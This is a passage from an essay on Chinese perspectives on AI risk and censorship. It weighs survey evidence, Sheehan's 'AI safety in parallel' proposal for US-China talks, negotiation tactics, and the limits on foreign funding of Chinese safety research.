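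Liu Shengyu's blog post is a rare case in which an author says where he is censoring himself. Liu imagined AI leading either to communism or to a world owned by a few technology companies. After a sentence on communism, he broke off, explaining that he was worried about the censors, and then described the company-owned dystopia at length. He presumably stopped because the party treats communism as its own subject. A reader who assumed that Chinese authors hold back their fears would have been wrong about him, because he held back the hopeful scenario.

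KPMG's survey could help to test Wang's explanation against the others. It covered 47 countries, so researchers could compare China with those that have similar incomes and freer media. If people there were just as optimistic, censorship would explain little of China's 69 per cent, and Wang should give more weight to consent. If people in China were much more optimistic, Chan's claim of a different outlook would look weaker. The nearest equivalent for experts is to ask Chinese AI researchers who have settled abroad, anonymously, how they rank the dangers, and compare their answers with what colleagues in China publish. A large gap would support Wang, while a small one would suggest that researchers in China mostly write what they think. Researchers who emigrate may differ from those who stay, but it would be hard to attribute a large gap to that alone.

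### In negotiations and laboratories

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, draws the most detailed practical advice from his reading. He calls it "AI safety in parallel": each country improves its own safeguards for its own reasons, and the two use talks to exchange methods and see what the other is doing. He argues that Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that he takes a risk "very seriously", but that after a few hours of technical questions they can usually tell whether anybody on the other side has thought hard about it. Because he believes Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones, he wants to help them test better.

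Sheehan also suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even a rival to have it. Colville's argument shows a gap in this rule. A better method for making models obey their operators could make a model 25 per cent safer by Sheehan's measure, and no more capable, while also helping a censor keep a chatbot on message. Chinese companies can already make their models refuse questions about Taiwan, so the extra help might be small, but a laboratory should at least consider it before sharing the method. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons don't raise this problem, though they risk teaching people what to build.

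Wang thinks cooperation on catastrophic risk is desirable and in part necessary, but she worries about who speaks for China. She expects Beijing to present one position as the whole country's. If American negotiators accept its priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns, they will strengthen the system that silences people with other concerns. They could put surveillance on their own list of AI risks, knowing that no Chinese delegate will raise it. Beijing might then refuse to discuss anything, which would be a serious loss if the next item is an incident channel. Lee's map suggests a more modest precaution, checking whether the people across the table can make a company do anything. A promise from CnAISDA is worth less than one from the CAC or the industry ministry.

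Schaefer's view implies that presentation matters, because a proposal that begins with America's need to preserve its lead will fail before anyone reaches the technical annex. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* similarly argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards. But Schaefer's view also makes Sheehan's advice harder to apply. Sheehan says that the talks must never become a trade of Chinese safety promises for looser chip controls, and that Americans should walk away if that is all Beijing wants. If Schaefer is right, the Chinese side will raise chips and distillation in the first hour, as proof that Washington's real aim is to hold China back. An American delegation that followed Sheehan's rule too strictly could leave over what was only an opening complaint. It would need to stay long enough to find out whether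 the Chinese side also had something to say about testing.

Foreign foundations that want to support Chinese safety research have limited choice in whom they fund. According to ChinaTalk, China's law on foreign non-profits requires them to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Funders would therefore end up paying the same state-approved institutions whether they share Sheehan's hopes or Wang's doubts. Those with doubts could still require, as a condition of the grant, that all results, including bad ones, be published in both Chinese and English.
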